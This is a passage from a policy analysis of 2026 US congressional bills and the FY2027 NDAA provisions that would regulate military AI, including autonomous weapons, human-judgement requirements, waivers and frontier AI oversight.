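| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | A general bar on fully autonomous weapons, with semi-autonomous ones allowed for missile defence and for ranking targets | The department may delay telling Congress about some uses | Sign-off by senior leaders, notice to Congress, documents and audits |
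| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly and Subramanyam) | Commanders or operators keep ultimate responsibility, with the training and design features to understand what the weapon is doing | None reported | Records of targeting decisions |
| RAIDA Act (Coons and Reed) | The department sorts systems by how much human judgement they need | Some systems escape review if the secretary finds them "safer and more reliable", people supervise them continuously and Congress does not object | Certification, testing and continued monitoring |

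The definitions in these bills matter as much as the rules. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets" without further human intervention. That definition would exclude Claude and Grok as they were used in Iran, because they worked inside Maven, where people made the final decision. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), Adam Schiff's bill, is broader because it covers semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to "prioritize" or "recommend" targets.

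Gillibrand's allowance for missile defence nearly answers the question Michael asked Anthropic about an incoming hypersonic missile. The allowance covers semi-autonomous systems, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, so a defence that has to fire before any human can react might still need one of the exceptions to her general ban.

Enforcement is the weak part of every bill. The department would test its own systems, keep its own records and report to Congress. Just Security's comparison mentions no penalty for a breach and no right for an injured person to sue. Another bill from the same Congress, on facial recognition by immigration officers, would let individuals seek penalties. Congress can deter breaches by calling a secretary to a hearing or cutting a programme's funding, if the majority is willing to do so.

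Almost all the sponsors were Democrats, which looked like a serious obstacle in a Congress that Republicans controlled, but some Republicans were also suspicious of military AI. The Republican senator Tom Cotton joined Mark Kelly on a separate bill about AI's effect on soldiers' skills. Vice President Vance told Air Force Academy graduates to "be jealous and selfish about your role as the decision maker". In early June Slotkin told NOTUS that she expected her bill to go into the NDAA's base text, the draft that the committee's leaders agree on before members vote on amendments. She took this as a sign of support from both parties.

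### The 2027 defence bill

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June by 44 votes to 12, according to MeriTalk. The Senate committee finished on 10 June, voting 18 to 9. Liang reports that the Senate committee's Republican majority accepted text that closely follows the Coons–Reed bill and borrows heavily from Kelly's.

Section 1647 of the Senate committee's draft would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law, including its two rounds of review. Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The draft defines this as the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system", to keep it within the law and to understand the setting in which the system operates. The department would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, test systems in realistic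 conditions and log failures and near misses. Section 1653 would add regulations to preserve a human chain of command.

The committee kept Slotkin's bans on three uses and removed her waiver, so the text of its draft is stricter than her bill. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that this was the committee's first attempt to regulate the field. The draft leaves out Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting, and Liang finds its protection against domestic surveillance less specific than the protections in the other Democratic senators' bills.

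The committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, and it provides for a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems (Breaking Defense, 2026), so the committee was not trying to slow the department down. The draft gives much of the testing to the department's office of operational test and evaluation, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds. An understaffed office could approve systems it has barely examined, or become a bottleneck that the department then asks Congress to remove.

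The House deferred more to the Pentagon. Section 1524 of its bill, which Representative Sara Jacobs proposed, orders the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 and lists subjects that the update must cover, such as human responsibility, testing and the ability to audit a system. The Pentagon would decide what the new directive required, and the president had already ordered it to rewrite the same document. Section 1502, which Jacobs also proposed, sets up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The House passed the bill on 22 July.

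The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) says the 8 December text came from the House's bill and the committee's own draft, not from a bill passed by the full Senate. The House committee published the 4,110-page text the same day. Marcia Smith (2026) wrote that evening in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the House Rules Committee would take it up on 9 December. The Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a measure to fund the government after that Friday, which the House was handling separately. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* also found that the chambers still disagreed.

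The first coverage of the text focused on aircraft, munitions and the Space Force and did not establish how much of section 1647 the negotiators had kept, so the three prohibitions are best read as what one Senate committee proposed in June. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to put strong limits in the bill. Congress has passed an NDAA every year since 1961 and presidents seldom veto one, so some version will very probably become law. Any particular section can still be dropped, as the House's restriction on data purchases was in 2023.

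### What "appropriate" human judgement allows

The Senate draft would ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase comes from the directive, which has never clearly defined it. The ban's scope therefore depends on what counts as appropriate, and the department would be the first to decide that.

A flexible word makes sense because a single fixed requirement would be too strict for some systems or too loose for others. A ship under missile attack has seconds to respond, and if a sailor had to approve each interception, the ship could be sunk. A drone searching a town for gunmen has more time but could kill many more people by mistake. The draft tries to deal with this by having the department place each system in one of two tiers according to its risk to life, with a level of human judgement to match each tier.

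The draft's definition of ultimate human responsibility sets a substantive requirement, perhaps a stricter one than the Pentagon would like. If an operator must be able to intervene, a drone probably could not keep searching for targets after an enemy has jammed its radio link, which is when autonomy is most useful. The Pentagon might answer that a timer or a boundary set before launch is enough to stop the drone. The draft's call for fail-safe mechanisms leaves some room for that answer, and a dispute seems likely.

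The definition is much less useful for weapons that a person fires on a machine's recommendation. Just Security reports that American forces selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign in Iran, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven. At that rate, ten reviewers working around the clock would have had about 14 minutes per target to check the intelligence, the risk to civilians and the law. A human approved the strikes in the sense that someone could have rejected them. Just Security points out that none of the bills specifies how much time, information or independence from the software a reviewer needs.

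Anthropic's exception for weapons was clearer than the Senate draft in one way, because it ruled out any weapon that chose its own targets, whatever the commander had considered beforehand. The Senate draft could permit such a weapon if the department judged that an officer's decision to launch it, with some means of supervision, was enough human judgement. A law that replaced the company's limit might forbid less, though it would cover every supplier.

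Supporters of Slotkin's waiver can argue that an open exception is safer than an absolute ban that commanders will quietly work around. Her bill would have limited the waiver to extraordinary circumstances and required evidence that the weapon made no more errors than a human doing a similar job. A weapon with Maven's early test record would have failed that standard. According to Just Security, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts, and only 30 percent in snow. A later system might pass in clear weather and still fail in snow, so the result would depend on which conditions the department chose to test.

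The argument against the waiver is that the official who wants the weapon also decides whether the circumstances are extraordinary. Secretary Hegseth had already claimed urgency to postpone the notice that the law required him to give Anthropic, so the committee had reason to drop the waiver. But even without a waiver, a secretary could decide that a small amount of human judgement is "appropriate" for a given weapon. He might not tell the committees, because in his view he would have made no exception. The phone-records programme rested on an equally flexible word, "relevant", which officials had interpreted in secret. A strict ban that depends on a vague term could therefore leave Congress knowing less than it would have under Slotkin's original bill, unless the law also required the department to report its interpretations.

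### The objection from slow legislation

Anyone who wants a statute has to answer the objection that Congress cannot keep up. According to this argument, by the time Congress passes a law, the department has signed its contracts and built its work around the models, and the law describes the technology as it was when drafted. The following timeline shows what Congress and the department each did, starting from Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026, which ordered that every contract include "any lawful use" language.

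| Days after 9 January | In Congress | At the Pentagon and the AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | | OpenAI signs its contract for classified networks |
| 51 to 81 | Slotkin introduces her bill | |
| 88 | | Anthropic announces its new model, Mythos |
| 108 | | Google signs its classified deal |
| 112 | | The Pentagon announces agreements with eight companies |
| 146 | The House committee approves its bill | |
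| 147 | | Trump orders a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 |
| 152 | The Senate committee approves its bill | |
| 180 | | Deadline for "any lawful use" in all contracts |
| 194 | The House passes its bill | |
| 234 | | ChatGPT and Grok join the Pentagon's unclassified platform |
| 244 | | About 90 percent of classified work has moved off Claude |
| 333 | Congressional leaders publish negotiated text | |

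The deadline for changing every contract passed two weeks before either chamber had held a vote. By the time the negotiated text appeared, the department had replaced its main supplier of classified AI and fought an air campaign with AI in its targeting software. In a sworn declaration quoted by Just Security, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said a version of Grok had helped send munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Anthropic had moved from Mythos to Mythos 5 before the House passed its bill.

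Congress was quick by its own standards. The Senate committee acted 103 days after OpenAI signed, while the European Union took about three years and nine months to get from a proposal to a ban on live facial recognition. The negotiated text came out 139 days after the House vote. Much of the lost time came before January. American forces had used Maven in the 2019 raid that killed the leader of Islamic State, as Just Security notes, so Congress had more than six years to consider the subject before Hegseth wrote his memorandum. It did not act in those years because too few members saw the subject as urgent, not because of procedure.

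Laws also take time to carry out after they pass. Section 1533 of the 2026 NDAA, which Trump signed in December 2025, requires the department to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses. The framework is due in June 2027, and the assessments of major systems are due in January 2028, just over two years after the signing. Basumallik and colleagues note that companies release new frontier models many times a year. Most of the models the department was using when Congress wrote the section will probably be obsolete before the assessments are due.

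Statutory definitions can also become outdated, as those in the surveillance statutes did when data brokers appeared. Section 1533 counts an AI system as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, and it excludes systems still in research. That is a sensible way to find widely used office software, but it could miss a powerful model that a few dozen planners use to choose targets. Basumallik and colleagues think the stakes may be highest in such cases.

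The scope of even an up-to-date definition can depend on one word. Kelly's bill covers weapons that select "and" engage targets, while another bill before the U.S. Congress covers those that can "identify, select, or engage" them. The second definition might include a camera system that only identifies tanks. Under Kelly's definition, a department could use one program to select targets and another to engage them, then argue that neither is an autonomous weapon. Congress may need another year to correct a poor choice of wording.

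### Replies to the objection

Congress can write rules about decisions instead of technologies. The Senate draft forbids the use of AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". That rule would apply to a model from 2026 and to its replacement in 2040, because Congress can say who must make the decision without knowing how the software works. The 2026 NDAA took the same approach to missile defence.

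A law requiring human approval works best where there is one clear moment of decision. Most military AI is used earlier, to find possible targets, study how people in an area live and move, and rank what to strike. Each step narrows the choices, so the officer who gives final approval may see only one option. The law could treat the earlier steps as decisions too, but Congress would have to list them, and the list would go out of date as the targeting process changed.

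A default ban with reported waivers can keep pace with AI because it applies from the first day, whatever companies release later, and officials can grant exceptions quickly and report them to Congress. Any delay then affects the agency that wants the new use. Slotkin's bill worked roughly like this for lethal force. The Institute for Law & AI would require Congress to pass a bill for each exception, which would protect the ban much better but make exceptions slow to obtain.

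Section 1061 lets the department take up to 30 days to report a waiver to the congressional committees. American and Israeli forces struck 17,000 targets in Iran in 40 days, according to figures from the watchdog Airwars cited by Just Security. If the department had issued a waiver on the first day and taken the full 30 days to report it, three quarters of the campaign would have been over before the committees heard of it. Lawmakers who objected would then have needed to pass a new law, probably with two-thirds of both chambers to overcome a veto. Coons and Reed would exempt certain weapons only if Congress had notice of their intended use and did not object. This would inform Congress earlier, but a busy committee might fail to object because nobody had read the notice.

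An expiry date forces Congress to reconsider a law, as it did with section 702, but that section grants a power. When a limit expires, the agency regains its freedom, and the limit's supporters have to win the vote again. California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired in this way. It would make more sense to put the expiry date on the waiver and make the ban permanent, with a duty to review the definitions.

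The yearly NDAA already gives Congress a regular chance to make corrections, though the schedule favours small changes that both parties will accept. Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 act. The committees have also repeatedly required reporting on Directive 3000.09, asking for a little more each time. After three years they had notices, briefings and reports, but no power to veto a weapon.

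Congress can also leave the details to officials, who can change a regulation faster than Congress can change a statute. Both versions of the 2027 bill do this, the House's much more than the Senate's. Governments handle most technical subjects this way, and legislators are poorly placed to set, for example, an acceptable error rate for recognising tanks. But most such subjects have a regulator separate from the body it regulates, whereas here the department would write the rules for itself, under a secretary who declared in a January memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

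Delegated work can also stall unnoticed. The 2026 act required the department to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April, with a report due in January 2027. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that the committee existed. The act gave it no staff or budget and did not require the department to announce its creation. A delegation would be harder to ignore if it had a deadline, a default rule that applied if the department missed it, and an inspector outside the secretary's control. The prohibitions in the Senate draft could serve as that default.

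The remaining response is to hold back deployment until a law exists, as the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown proposed for the intelligence agencies. Only this response ensures that the technology isn't used before it is regulated. It also gives the people who want the technology a reason to press Congress for a law, since they can't use it until one passes. But 333 days would be a long time to go without the best models in a war.

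Only a law can force the Pentagon to delay a military use of AI until Congress passes a permanent rule. Without one, any delay depends on the Pentagon, which adopted the opposite policy in January, or on the companies that sell it AI. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, and the Pentagon replaced it. A pause agreed by all the leading developers would be more effective, but they would have to trust one another to keep it, and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms before Anthropic gave its final refusal. Congress can act fairly quickly if it suspends only one named use for a year while it works on the permanent rule. A one-sentence suspension is easier to draft than section 1647, although it needs the same votes and the president's signature.

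### The frontier AI bills

Three other proposals would regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of new models and let the government block dangerous ones. None was law in early December.

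The duties that Transformer describes fall on developers. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. Because these rules cover which models may exist and who may sell them, they would not stop the Pentagon from using an approved model to profile Americans or pick targets. An evaluation might show that a model is too unreliable for weapons, which would help a developer or a committee argue against that use, but the Pentagon could still use it.

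Bills that let the Commerce Department block AI releases would give the executive new power over the companies, including any that refuse its terms. The department could treat a supplier that accepts the government's terms more leniently than one that refuses, and the penalties on Anthropic make this a realistic concern. The bills would need safeguards, such as published reasons and quick court review. Schiff has sponsored both the HALO Act, which covers what the military does with AI, and the MONITOR Act, which covers what developers release, and passing one would not accomplish what the other is meant to do.
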